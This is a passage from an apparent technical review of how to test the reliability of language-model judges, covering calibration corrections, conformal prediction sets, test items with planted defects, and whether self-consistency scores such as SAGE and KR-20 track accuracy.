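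Most of the improvement on JudgeBench came from lowering the judge's confidence, with little gain in telling right verdicts from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.581 with activations and 0.580 with stated confidence for Llama 70B, and 0.712 and 0.692 for Qwen 32B. The Qwen result also shows that stated confidence isn't always as uninformative as Badshah and colleagues found, perhaps partly because Radharapu and colleagues had their judges reason about their uncertainty before giving a verdict.

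Reading the judge's activations still requires labels, because the linear model has to be trained on verdicts that someone has marked right or wrong. Retraining the judge may make that linear model obsolete. The method also requires access to the judge's internal states, which rules out most commercial models.

### Carrying a correction to another task

Calibration would be cheap if a developer could fit a correction once, on a task with labels, and reuse it elsewhere. Afrin and Shihab tested this with two standard corrections. Each takes the judge's stated probability s, converts it to log-odds, adjusts it and converts it back:

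temperature scaling: σ(logit(s) / T)

Platt scaling: σ(a × logit(s) + b)

Temperature scaling moves every probability toward or away from 50% by an amount that depends on T. Platt scaling can also shift all the probabilities up or down by changing b.

In the main experiment, eight small judges stated the probability that each answer was correct, for answers in eight domains including mathematics, code and summaries. Answer keys, code tests and text-matching rules supplied most of the labels. Afrin and Shihab fitted each correction in one domain and applied it in another, which gave 448 transfers. They also fitted each one on 16 labeled items from the new domain. They counted a transfer as harmful if the Brier score was worse with the correction than without it.

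| Correction | Labels from the new domain | ECE | Transfers that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.393 | – |
| Temperature scaling from another domain | 0 | 0.281 | 13% |
| Platt scaling from another domain | 0 | 0.371 | 34% |
| Platt scaling, adjusted for label shift | 0 | 0.439 | 49% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 | 0.254 | 9% |
| Platt scaling | 16 | 0.257 | 12% |

Platt scaling fitted on another domain probably did more harm than temperature scaling fitted the same way, because its intercept b reflects the accuracy in the old domain. If 80% of the answers were right in the old domain and 30% are right in the new one, the correction pushes the probabilities in the wrong direction.

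The adjustment for label shift is meant to fix this without new labels. It assumes that the proportion of right answers changes between domains, but that what right and wrong answers look like stays the same. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) uses the same assumption to estimate calibration error on a new task from labeled data on an old one. Afrin and Shihab's adjustment helped on artificial data they built to satisfy the assumption. On the real domains, it made the average result worse than no correction, so the assumption must have failed there.

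Sixteen labels from the right domain helped more than a correction taken from the wrong one, but the figures are rough. The 95% interval for the 9% harm rate runs from 0% to 24%. Each test had only 24 items, too few to estimate ECE precisely, so even a calibrated judge could show an ECE above 0.1 by chance.

Platt scaling fitted on another domain may hurt better judges more. It did harm in 55% of transfers for four newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whose uncorrected probabilities were better to begin with. It also worsened Claude Sonnet 4.5's average Brier score by 0.052, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new domain improved the score by the same amount. Claude was the only frontier model in the study.

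### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction replaces a single score with a set of scores that will contain the human score at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. It works with any judge, however badly calibrated. Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared nine versions of the method on judges' ratings. The simplest version has four steps:

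1. Collect n items that people have already scored, and have the judge score them too.
2. For each item, record the distance between the judge's score and the human score.
3. Sort the distances from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where α is the acceptable miss rate and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this distance q̂.
4. For a new item, report every score within q̂ of the judge's score.

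With 99 labeled items and a miss rate of 10%, q̂ is the 90th smallest distance. If q̂ is 1 and the judge gives a new summary a 4 on a scale of 1 to 5, the set is {3, 4, 5}.

The guarantee requires the labeled items and the new ones to be exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same mix in no particular order. Labels from another task therefore don't suffice. A 90% guarantee requires at least nine labeled items, because with fewer the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list. The 90% rate is an average over items, so the sets could miss far more than 10% of the hardest ones.

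A set can satisfy the guarantee and still be uninformative, because a set of all possible scores always contains the human score. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) applied the method to four judges on 240 summaries from SummEval, using half the items for calibration in each of 20 random splits. Every combination of judge and criterion met the 90% target, but for fluency and consistency with the source, the average set contained between 4.5 and 5.0 of the five possible scores.

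Wide sets can come from a constant bias rather than erratic judging. If a judge scored every summary exactly two points below the human score, q̂ would be 2, and a score of 3 would produce the full set {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, even though adding two points to each of the judge's scores would make them match the human scores exactly.

Gupta and Kumar propose using the width of the set as a warning about individual items. Across 1,918 observations, width had a rank correlation of 0.576 with the distance between the judge's score and the human one. That figure pools all the judges and criteria, however, and within single criteria the correlation was much weaker:

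| Criterion | Correlation between width and error |
|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.34 |
| Coherence | 0.16 |
| Fluency | 0.15 |
| Relevance | −0.01 |

Much of the pooled correlation follows from how the method works. It sets q̂ from a judge's past errors on a criterion, so pairs of judge and criterion with large errors get wide sets. Within one pair, q̂ is fixed, and the width varies only because sets are cut off at the ends of the scale. If q̂ is 1, a score of 4 gives {3, 4, 5} and a score of 5 gives {4, 5}. Summaries with the same score always get the same width, so the width doesn't indicate which of them the judge got wrong.

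Some versions that Sheng and colleagues tested avoid this by using the probabilities the judge assigns to every possible score, which can differ between items with the same final score. But on their smaller test sets, with about 100 items for calibration, several versions fell short of 90%. The worst result for GPT-4o mini was 69%, on answers to reading-comprehension questions.

For pairwise verdicts, Badshah and colleagues use a related method to decide which verdicts to accept. They rank verdicts by confidence averaged over both orders, then use human labels to find the lowest cutoff that keeps the error rate among accepted verdicts within a limit. For a limit of 10%, there must be at least 10 × (errors + 1) labeled verdicts above the cutoff, so a group of 100 may contain at most nine errors. With 1,000 labeled pairs from MT-Bench, this rule accepted 25% of Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts and 54%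 of Llama-3.1-70B's. About 10% of the accepted verdicts were wrong, compared with 27% of all verdicts for Qwen and 25% for Llama.

A tester can rank verdicts by risk without labels, but needs labels to choose a cutoff that achieves a given error rate. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, score the risk that a panel of judges has picked the wrong answer. The score rises when the panel's average probability is close to 50%, when a judge's confidence is low or differs from what the other judges' responses predict, and when reordering the answers or changing the rubric shifts the probabilities. On all five benchmarks tested, the half of the verdicts with the lowest risk scores had a lower error rate than the full set. On MMLU, 6.2% of that half were wrong, compared with 23.0% of all verdicts. On Chatbot Arena, the figures were 19.5% and 34.3%. The error rate in the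 low-risk half was thus about three times as high on Chatbot Arena as on MMLU, a difference the tester could not have measured without labels.

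## Test items whose right answer is known by construction

Constructed labels can reveal errors that an order swap misses. If the tester adds a mistake to a correct answer and the judge picks the damaged version in both orders, its choices are consistent, but the label shows that both are wrong.

### Ways to build an item

The question about bread dough can illustrate three methods, and a short program a fourth:

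- Show the judge the same explanation twice. The right verdict is a tie, and any preference is an error.
- Damage a correct explanation by changing "carbon dioxide" to "oxygen". The right verdict is the original.
- List the points that a full explanation needs, then write one answer with the first three points and another with the first four. The longer list includes everything in the shorter one, so the answer with four points is better. Comparing points 1 and 2 with points 3, 4 and 5 wouldn't work, because someone would have to decide which points matter more.
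- Ask for a program that finds the largest number in a list, and write a faulty version that starts its running maximum at zero. A computer can run it on all 399 lists of one to three whole numbers from −3 to 3. The program fails on the 39 lists that contain only negative numbers, so a correct program is better.

In mathematics, a tester can put errors in the working and the final answer separately. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) describes such a test on 720 solutions, where a program replaces numbers with near misses, for instance by swapping two digits. Suppose a solution calculates 3 × 14 = 42 and gives 42 as its answer. If the program changes the working to 3 × 14 = 44 but leaves the answer as 42, a judge that reads only the last line will still accept the solution.

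### Identical answers and the 102-item study

Identical pairs are the easiest items to make, but a judge that called every pair a tie would pass. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues therefore also tested whether judges could tell right answers from wrong ones. They took 102 prompts from *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark that gives most prompts one right answer and three wrong ones. Each judge compared a right answer with an exact copy and with a wrong answer of similar length.

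The researchers used two prompts. In the neutral one, they asked which response better answered the request. In the strict one, they allowed a choice only if one response had a "material quality advantage" and asked for a tie when the evidence was insufficient.

Two judges, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.6-35B, never preferred one of two identical answers under either prompt. If the items are independent, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate, given 102 successes and no failures, is 1 − 0.05^(1/102), or 2.9%. The table shows the same judges' results on the pairs with one right and one wrong answer, each shown in both orders.

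| Judge | Prompt | Right | Tie | Wrong | Lower limit on share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Neutral | 168 | 1 | 35 | 0.779 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Strict | 120 | 67 | 16 | 0.539 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Neutral | 178 | 3 | 23 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Strict | 162 | 14 | 28 | 0.745 |

Both judges met the working threshold of 0.75 for the lower limit with the neutral prompt but missed it with the strict one, Qwen3.6-35B only narrowly. One strict verdict from Qwen2.5-32B was unusable.

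Whether the strict prompt made Qwen2.5-32B a worse judge depends on how bad a tie is compared with a wrong choice. The prompt turned many right choices into ties, but it also cut wrong choices from 35 to 16. If the unusable verdict counts as wrong, the strict prompt is better whenever a tie is less than about 27% as bad as a wrong choice. The strict prompt made Qwen3.6-35B a worse judge however ties are weighted, since it led to more ties and more wrong choices.

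A useful judge can also fail on identical answers. When Usami and colleagues reran the 102 items on gpt-oss-120b with the neutral prompt, it picked the right answer in 89% of verdicts but preferred one of two identical answers on two items. That is a failure rate of 2%, but the upper limit on the rate is 6.0%, above the 5% they allowed.

The false-preference rate also depends on which identical texts are used. Llama-3.1-8B declared a tie in all 40 verdicts on identical ordinary texts but picked a winner in all 80 verdicts on empty or whitespace-only answers. Pooling the two sets would give a false-preference rate of 67%, although the rate on ordinary text was zero.

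### An overall pass that hides a weakness

Usami and colleagues then ran another judge, Qwen3.5-35B, on 485 more items from the same benchmark. The judge never preferred one of two identical answers. It picked the right answer in 86% of verdicts with the neutral prompt and 80% with the strict one, and passed overall with both prompts.

The judge did far worse on the 77 items about following precise instructions, such as a word limit. With the strict prompt, it was right in 58 of 154 verdicts (38%) on these items, compared with 88% on all the others. With the neutral prompt, it was right in 91 of 154 (59%). Ties count as misses, so the 38% doesn't mean that the judge usually preferred the wrong answer.

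These 77 items made up 16% of the 485-item set. If they had made up just over a quarter, the strict average would have dropped below 0.75, so the overall pass depended on the mix of items. A developer whose product must follow precise instructions would learn more from the score on these items than from the average over the full set.

### Quality ladders and equivalent programs

A quality ladder shows how large a difference between answers must be for a judge to detect it. Usami and colleagues used a ladder in which each answer kept everything in the one below it and added one required element. On pairs of unequal answers from this ladder, Llama-3.1-8B did little better than chance when the answers differed by one requirement and performed perfectly when they differed by five.

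On the ladder, a strict prompt cut Qwen2.5-32B's false preferences between answers with the same elements from 26% of verdicts to zero. But the model's success rate on pairs one element apart fell from 94% to 50%, because it now called many of them ties.

The top of this ladder, a gap of five elements, is less convincing because the better answer was four words shorter in all ten tasks. A judge that always picked the shorter answer would have scored 100% there.

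A tester can't easily prove that two differently worded answers are equally good, but a computer can prove it for programs with a limited set of inputs. The same researchers built 96 programming tasks from eight templates. Each task had a correct program, a different program that did the same thing, and a faulty one. They ran the programs on every permitted input, 51,960 in all.

Three judges declared a tie on every equivalent pair, in both orders and under both prompts. They could also tell correct programs from faulty ones. gpt-oss-120b always picked the correct program, and Qwen3.8 did so in about 96% of verdicts. Llama did far worse on reworded text, where it almost always chose by position. But these three judges were newer, the programs were simple, and the prompts told them to ignore style, length and efficiency.

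### BabelJudge

KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, used damaged answers to compare a judge's performance across languages. A program took ten reference answers in each of four languages and applied five edits at two levels of severity:

- It dropped sentences from the end.
- It reordered sentences.
- It changed numbers.
- It deleted names.
- It added repeated sentences, which made the answer both longer and worse.

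This gave 100 pairs per language. The judge, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B, evaluated each pair in both orders. The last three columns below follow from KC's figures if the judge never declared a tie, because accuracy is then the share of pairs it got right in both orders plus half the share where its verdict flipped with the order.

| Language | Accuracy | Order consistency | Right in both orders | Flipped | Wrong in both orders |
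|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.815 | 0.630 | 63 | 37 | 0 |
| Hindi | 0.835 | 0.670 | 67 | 33 | 0 |
| Arabic | 0.770 | 0.640 | 59 | 36 | 5 |
| Swahili | 0.660 | 0.480 | 40 | 52 | 8 |

The English flip rate alone is consistent with any judge accuracy from 18.5% to 81.5%. The constructed labels show that the accuracy was 81.5%, because every verdict that stayed the same after the swap was right.

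The judge could detect the damage in Swahili, though not well. It was right in both orders on 40 pairs and wrong in both on 8. Random verdicts would also flip on about half the pairs, but they would be right in both orders on about 25 and wrong in both on about 25. KC therefore overstates the result when it describes the Swahili verdicts as effectively random under order swaps.

KC also reports that a composite reliability score fell by 23 points between Hindi and Swahili, and argues that accuracy understates the gap. But the two scores, 0.714 and 0.550, differ by 16 points, slightly less than the 17.5-point difference in accuracy.

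The test items may partly explain the gap between languages. There are only ten texts per language, and some edits may have changed nothing. An answer without digits has no numbers to change, a single sentence can't be reordered, and a program can't use capital letters to find names in Hindi or Arabic. If an edit changes nothing, the two answers are identical, but one is still labelled as better.

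*Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compares more closely matched content, using English social media posts that people had already labeled and machine translations of them into Swahili. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy in judging whether a post described a source of stress fell from 90.3% in English to 82.3% in Swahili. Its accuracy in judging whether a post concerned COVID fell from 96.4% to 92.4%. The direction matches KC's result, but no native speaker checked the translations, so some of the drop may come from poor translation.

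### Judge Reliability Harness

The *Judge Reliability Harness*, by Dev, Sloan and colleagues, adds constructed labels to its tests of layout, wording and length. In its label-flip test, a language model rewrites a response so that it clearly breaks the rubric, and the judge should reverse its verdict. Four judges reversed their verdicts in only 50% of cases on FORTRESS, a benchmark about misuse of AI, and 63% on HarmBench, which covers harmful content. The FORTRESS test had ten items, so a single judge's score has a standard error of about 16 points.

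The harness also builds items for pointwise judges. A model writes essays meant to deserve each score from 1 to 6, and a second model checks that they do. The judges matched the intended score on 68% of these essays, but matched the expected score on only 37.5% of unaltered copies of benchmark essays. The constructed essays were probably easier to score, partly because the check removes borderline cases.

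The results on unaltered copies also cast doubt on the paper's conclusion that changes in layout hurt judges' performance more than changes in meaning. On the essays, the judges averaged 42.5% across three layout tests, which is no worse than their score on the unaltered copies.

Another test edits the records of AI agents' actions to add or remove a violation of the rubric. Claude Opus 4.5 missed 5 of 16 planted violations and flagged 1 of 16 records that should have passed. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 2 and wrongly flagged 4. Both judges were right on 26 of 32 records, so accuracy alone would not show that Claude was too lenient and Gemini too severe.

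These items still needed human work. Reviewers had to correct 14 of the 16 records with planted violations, mainly because GPT-4o's safety training limited the edits it would make.

### When the label is wrong

A faulty item can make a good judge look bad. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) gives an example in which the judge GLM-5.2 had a selection accuracy of 0.64 on Turkish pairs and 0.96 on English ones. The gap remained when the test grew from 50 pairs to 500. The problem in Turkish disappeared when a different model wrote the false answers, so Ballı first concluded that GLM struggled with one model's writing.

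The real cause was a software setting that cut off the false answers after five tokens, or word pieces. Of these answers, 81% were the beginnings of phrases such as "Of course", 12% were exact copies of the true answer, and the rest were fragments. Ballı found the problem only by reading about twenty of the answers. After the fix, GLM's selection accuracy on that model's pairs rose from 0.61 to 1.00.

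When a program damages the test texts, another program can check some of its work. Ballı had a program that was meant to change a number in each of 50 sentences silently skip 20 of them, and a simple comparison of the texts before and after caught all 20. This comparison shows only whether a text changed, so in the Turkish set it would have missed the fragments, but it would have flagged the exact copies, which would have been enough warning.

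Reading a sample of the items is more likely to catch common faults than rare ones. A tester who reads 20 items has about a 99% chance of seeing at least one faulty item if 20% of the items are faulty, but a 64% chance if 5% are.

A text can also change without changing the right verdict. Chen and colleagues edited scientific claims and asked three annotators to check the edits. A majority confirmed the intended effect for 246 of the 288 edits meant to make a claim too strong. Of the 190 edits meant to be harmless, only 96 were usable. Nearly all the rejected ones had lengthened the text, and the annotators couldn't agree on whether these edits changed the claim. Some of the supposed filler, such as "as is well known", added something that the evidence didn't show.

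In specialist fields, checking that a planted error makes an answer worse takes expertise. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) describes planting errors in medical answers. A model checked whether each error could plausibly affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment, and clinicians then reviewed the items. The tester no longer needs a human to label every judgment, but still needs people to confirm that the items are sound.

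Machine checks can miss faults too. *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied models that turn planning problems into equations and code. The usual check is whether the program finds the same best value as a reference solution. For some models, up to 31.1% of the answers that passed this check still contained faults. Suppose a delivery problem allows at most ten trucks, and a model leaves out that limit. If the cheapest plan needs only seven, the program still gets the right cost and passes the check.

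### From planted defects to real ones

Even with perfect labels, a judge that detects planted defects may miss real ones. Planted defects tend to be local, such as one wrong number in an otherwise good answer. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that a judge missed most of the defects that human review found in conversations where AI agents handled real transactions. In a sample of these conversations, two annotators agreed on eight defects. Seven of them arose across several turns, so editing a single reply wouldn't reproduce them.

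A judge's success at catching one kind of defect is also weak evidence that it will catch another. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026), judges detected most of the false findings that researchers had added to reports. But when researchers removed more than one finding from a report, every method undercounted the omissions. A test that only added false findings would not have revealed this weakness.

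*LLM as a Meta-Judge* (Eigler, Libovický and Hurych, 2026) measured how well planted damage can replace human ratings in evaluating automatic text metrics, though it did not test model judges. Language models altered reference texts to degrees ranging from harmless paraphrase to severe fabrication, and the researchers ranked the metrics by how well their scores followed the damage. They then compared this ranking with one based on human ratings. The rank correlation reached 0.956 for answers to Czech questions. For news summaries, it was 0.833 when Qwen 3 30B wrote the damaged texts and 0.043 when Llama 3.3 70B did, both with worked examples in the prompt. Planted damage can therefore be anything from an excellent substitute for human ratings to a useless one, and the researchers needed human ratings to tell how good it was in each case.

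Planted errors may not be good substitutes for real ones, even when they resemble them. The planted errors in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) included nearly all the mistakes the models made in multiplication, yet training on them failed to teach the models to correct their own work. This is only indirect evidence about judges, since training a model differs from testing one.

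A judge may also pick the right answer for the wrong reason. A shortened answer may end abruptly, and a judge that penalizes odd endings will reject it even without detecting the missing content. Chen and colleagues found that a program using only surface features, such as length and punctuation, picked the labeled answer in 62.4% of pairs from RewardBench 2, compared with 50% for guessing. Usami and colleagues matched their pairs for length, which removes that clue but leaves other surface features.

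Public items raise a similar problem, because a model may have seen them in training. RewardBench 2 and the collection from which KC took the reference answers are both public. Making a new damaged version of a public answer doesn't fully solve this, since the judge may prefer the original because it is familiar. A useful control pairs the original with a harmless paraphrase. If the judge picks the original as often over the paraphrase as over the damaged version, its success isn't evidence that it noticed the damage.

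With sound items and such controls, a good score establishes a floor on competence: the judge can detect that defect, at least in the form the tester planted. It doesn't establish a floor on accuracy in use, because real defects may be subtler and come in a different mix. If a share s_k of real defects is of type k, and the judge detects a share d_k of that type, then

share of real defects detected = Σ_k s_k × d_k

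Suppose a judge detects 95% of wrong numbers and 10% of omissions, and that these rates hold for real answers. If 80% of real defects are wrong numbers and the rest are omissions, it will detect 78% of all defects. If the proportions are reversed, it will detect 27%. Planted items can be used to estimate the detection rates, but the proportions of each defect type have to come from real answers in which someone has found the defects.

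## Self-consistency as a substitute for accuracy

Planted defects take work to build and check, and a judge's score on them doesn't give its accuracy on real answers. Another proposal takes less work because it doesn't require right answers. The tester measures how well a judge's verdicts agree with one another and treats the result as a measure of accuracy. The strong form of the claim is that the more consistent of two judges is also the more accurate, so a developer can choose between them without collecting labels.

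A judge can be perfectly consistent and always wrong, so consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. Few real judges behave like that, though, so consistency might still be correlated with accuracy among the models people use. Finding out whether it is requires experiments with labels.

### Three kinds of consistency

Repeat agreement is the share of items on which a judge gives the same verdict when it receives the same input again. Stability under reworded prompts is the share on which the verdict stays the same when the tester rewords the instructions without changing their meaning. Transitivity means that if a judge prefers answer A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. If it prefers C to A instead, the three verdicts form a cycle, and no ranking of the answers fits them.

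A judge can produce a cycle by following a sensible rule. Suppose it compares explanations of why dough rises on three criteria and picks whichever does better on two of them.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Detail | C | A | B |

A beats B on accuracy and detail, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and detail.

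If the three answers have a true order, at least one verdict in a cycle is wrong, so cycles prove errors just as flips do. The absence of cycles proves much less. Three comparisons without ties have eight possible outcomes, only two of which are cycles, so a judge that tossed a coin for every pair would still be transitive on 75% of triples.

### The case from SAGE

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for the claim in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* Their test suite, SAGE, uses no human annotation. It has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to a question in both orders, giving 30 verdicts per question. Six models of very different ability wrote the answers in the easy set, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all the answers in the hard set, so those are closer in quality. Feng and colleagues put the cost of a full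 run at under $7, compared with about $82,000 for the same number of human verdicts.

SAGE gives each judge two scores, and lower is better on both:

- The local score is the share of pairs on which the two orders give conflicting verdicts. This is the flip rate, except that a move between a win and a tie also counts.
- The global score is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking, with ties allowed.

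The table shows six of the 13 models they tested.

| Judge | Local, easy set | Global, easy set | Local, hard set | Global, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.072 | 1.09 | 0.250 | 4.08 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.126 | 1.92 | 0.388 | 6.08 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.143 | 2.16 | 0.436 | 6.70 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.164 | 2.50 | 0.502 | 7.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.221 | 3.41 | 0.573 | 8.87 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.279 | 4.43 | 0.464 | 7.69 |

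Feng and colleagues then compared the 13 models' consistency scores with their error rates on two labeled benchmarks. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, the rank correlation was 0.802 for the local score and 0.791 for the global score. On 599 of SAGE's own questions, for which RewardBench 2 provides correct answers, the correlations were 0.890 and 0.879. They conclude that their scores can serve as "a strong proxy for accuracy".

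They also argue that verdicts that contradict one another can't all be right, so the global score is a lower bound on the number of errors. On the hard set, for example, an average of at least 4.08 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 30 verdicts per question (13.6%) were wrong. As with the flip rate, though, a low score doesn't show that a judge is accurate.

The global score also adds little to the local one. Each flipped pair requires at least one change of verdict, so the global score is at least 15 times the local score. Flips account for at least 89% of the global score for all 13 models on both sets. Gemini 2.5 Pro's flips alone prove an error rate of 12.5% on the hard set, and requiring a single ranking raises that by only about one point. The two correlations on each benchmark are therefore nearly the same result.

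### How much the correlations can bear

The correlations are good evidence that judges that contradict themselves more also tend to make more mistakes, but with only 13 models the estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval around a correlation of 0.80 runs from roughly 0.4 to 0.94. The RewardBench 2 figures also come from questions that SAGE uses. If the error rates count the same verdicts as the consistency scores, the two measures are partly correlated by construction, because a judge that flips on a pair with a true winner must be wrong at least once.

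A high correlation across 13 models can also hide the misranking of two of them. Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, was more consistent than GPT-5-Chat on both sets. Either the small model is the better judge or consistency ranks this pair in the wrong order, and the consistency scores alone are not enough to tell which.

A judge can also be consistent in one way but not in another. Feng and colleagues had the same 13 models score each answer separately, then checked how often each model also preferred the higher-scoring answer in a direct comparison. GPT-5-Chat matched most often, on 77.7% of easy pairs and 41.5% of hard ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the best scores for order consistency, matched on 68.5% and 32.5%. Based on the published figures, the rank correlation between the two kinds of consistency across the 13 models is about 0.34 on the easy set and −0.34 on the hard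 one. Tied scores may explain some of the mismatches, but on the hard set a judge chosen by one measure would tend to do badly on the other, so at most one of them can be a good proxy for accuracy there.

Reading consistency as accuracy is also misleading when people are compared with models. Feng and colleagues had 20 graduate students judge 50 of the questions, and gave the two orders of each pair to different students to keep them from remembering their first verdict. The students' local score therefore includes disagreement between people, while a model's score includes only its disagreement with itself. The students scored 0.145 on the easy set and 0.332 on the hard one. If the score measured accuracy, the easy-set result would make them worse judges than Qwen3-4B.

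### Judges that repeat their mistakes

Repeat agreement is the easiest kind of consistency to measure and the weakest evidence of accuracy. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) used GPT-2, a very small model, to write 300 answers to 100 questions. Nine people scored every answer from 0 to 100, and two locally run model judges scored each answer three times with the same rubric.

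| Measure | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average score minus human average | +23.0 points | +9.5 points |

The more repeatable judge was less accurate. The difference in correlation could be due to chance, but the difference in distance is well beyond the margin of error. Llama-3-8B's correlation with people was 0.592 on factual questions and 0.026 on mathematics, so its overall repeatability did not reveal that its mathematics scores were nearly unrelated to quality.

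Rerunning a judge can reveal only the errors that vary from run to run. A judge that misunderstands a calculation will probably misunderstand it the same way next time, and one that scores everything 23 points too high will do so again. Averaging three runs removes some random variation but leaves both errors.

Tiwari's correlations may understate how well these judges would do on better material. GPT-2 is so weak that many of its answers were probably bad, and a narrow range of quality lowers correlations. The human scores may also be a problem. The average correlation between two annotators was 0.967, which is surprisingly high for people scoring open-ended text independently. If they influenced one another, the human average is a less certain standard than it seems. Even with these caveats, the gap between 97.3% repeat agreement and a correlation of 0.275 is too large for repeat agreement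 to be used as a measure of accuracy.

Qwen 3 8B, the most repeatable judge in Norman and colleagues' study, shows the same pattern on better material. Lowering the temperature can also raise repeat agreement without improving the judge. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% at temperature 1.

### Coefficients that depend on the answers

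Educational testing offers more sophisticated measures of consistency. One is KR-20, the coefficient from Zhu's checklist experiment:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / s²)

K is the number of items, pⱼ is the share of answers that the judge credits with item j, and s² is the variance of the total scores. The coefficient is high when an answer that satisfies one item tends to satisfy the others.

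That tendency depends mostly on the answers. Suppose a perfect judge applies a ten-item checklist to two sets of answers, and each item is present in half of the answers in both sets:

| Set of answers | Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) | Variance of totals | KR-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half contain all ten items and half contain none | 2.5 | 25 | 1 |
| Each item is present or absent at random | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

The judge makes no errors on either set, yet its KR-20 coefficient is 1 on the first and 0 on the second. A judge that got every verdict wrong would have the same coefficients, so KR-20 can't be used to tell the two judges apart. Reversing every verdict changes each pⱼ to 1 − pⱼ and a total of 7 to a total of 3, which leaves the sum of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) and the variance of the totals unchanged.

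This explains why Zhu's judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, had almost the same KR-20 (0.5223) as verdicts with no errors (0.5231), although it was wrong on 4.72% of verdicts. It also explains why the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 in simulations where only the variety of the answers changed. A judge with a 20% error rate could look slightly more consistent than one with a 10% error rate (0.457 against 0.451) if it scored a more varied set of answers.

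The close match between 0.5223 and 0.5231 was partly luck. If the judge had made the same number of errors at random, the coefficient would have fallen to about 0.470. But the errors were clustered, with more than half on three of the 13 questions. When a judge is too generous to an answer on several items at once, its scores on those items appear to agree, which makes the judge look more consistent. This false agreement brought the coefficient back up.

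Zhu tested only one judge on artificial answers, but the argument from the formula doesn't depend on that judge or those answers. Zhu recommends also calculating any such coefficient on labeled verdicts, to see what an error-free judge would score on the same material. A tester without labels can still use KR-20 to evaluate the checklist itself, by checking whether it ranks answers coherently.

### Stability under reworded prompts

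KR-20 comes from a single prompt, so the judge's sensitivity to wording never enters it. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* varies the prompt in three small ways: it adds typing errors, inserts line breaks or replaces a few words with synonyms. Item response theory, which examiners use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions, then separates the quality of an answer from the effect of the wording:

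P(score is at least k) = σ(α_p(θⱼ − β_pk))

Here θⱼ is the quality of answer j as the judge perceives it, and it stays the same under every wording. For wording p, α_p is how sharply the judge distinguishes answers, and β_pk is how good an answer must seem to earn a score of k.

The method produces two measures. Marginal reliability is the share of the variation in estimated θ that isn't estimation error, and the cut-off is 0.7. Prompt consistency measures how much the spread of θ among answers with the same score changes across four wordings of the prompt. It is the standard deviation of the four spreads divided by their mean, and a value below 0.1 counts as consistent. None of the seven judges passed both tests on every criterion.

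Neither measure shows whether the judge is right. The estimates of θ come from the judge's own scores, so if a judge rewards length, θ will largely measure length, and a stable preference for length will produce a high reliability. Judges that scored generated images, for example, had reliabilities between 0.80 and 0.96, the highest in the study, but their scores had almost no correlation with human scores. They failed the prompt consistency test, so the complete procedure would have rejected them, but a check of reliability alone would have accepted them all.

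Prompt consistency can miss a change that shifts every score equally. Suppose a judge gives scores from 2 to 5 with the original prompt, and a typing error in the prompt makes it lower every score by one point. Answers that shared a score still do, so θ varies as much within each group as before, and the measure is a perfect 0. A tester who cares about pass marks should also count how many scores change.

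Marginal reliability also depends on the rating scale. When GPT-4o rated the naturalness of dialogues, its reliability was 0.57 on a three-point scale and 0.95 on a five-point scale. By the study's reading of the 0.7 cut-off, the lower figure suggests that a model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge", but the same model was well above the cut-off on the five-point scale.

The study uses these measures only as a first phase, which is a more modest role than SAGE gives to consistency.

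### Cycles in practice

Research on cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, offers some support both for and against using self-consistency as a substitute for accuracy. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two judges compare sets of three chatbots on the AlpacaEval questions, showing each pair of answers in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed a cycle on 4% to 8% of questions, most often when the three chatbots were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weaker model, was clearly less consistent, with cycles on 21% to 23% of questions, not far below the 25% expected from coin tosses.

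Position bias caused many of these cycles, but GPT-4-Turbo also produced some on questions where its preferences for all three pairs stayed the same when the order was swapped. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced its position bias but led to more cycles, so a prompt change can improve one kind of consistency while harming another.

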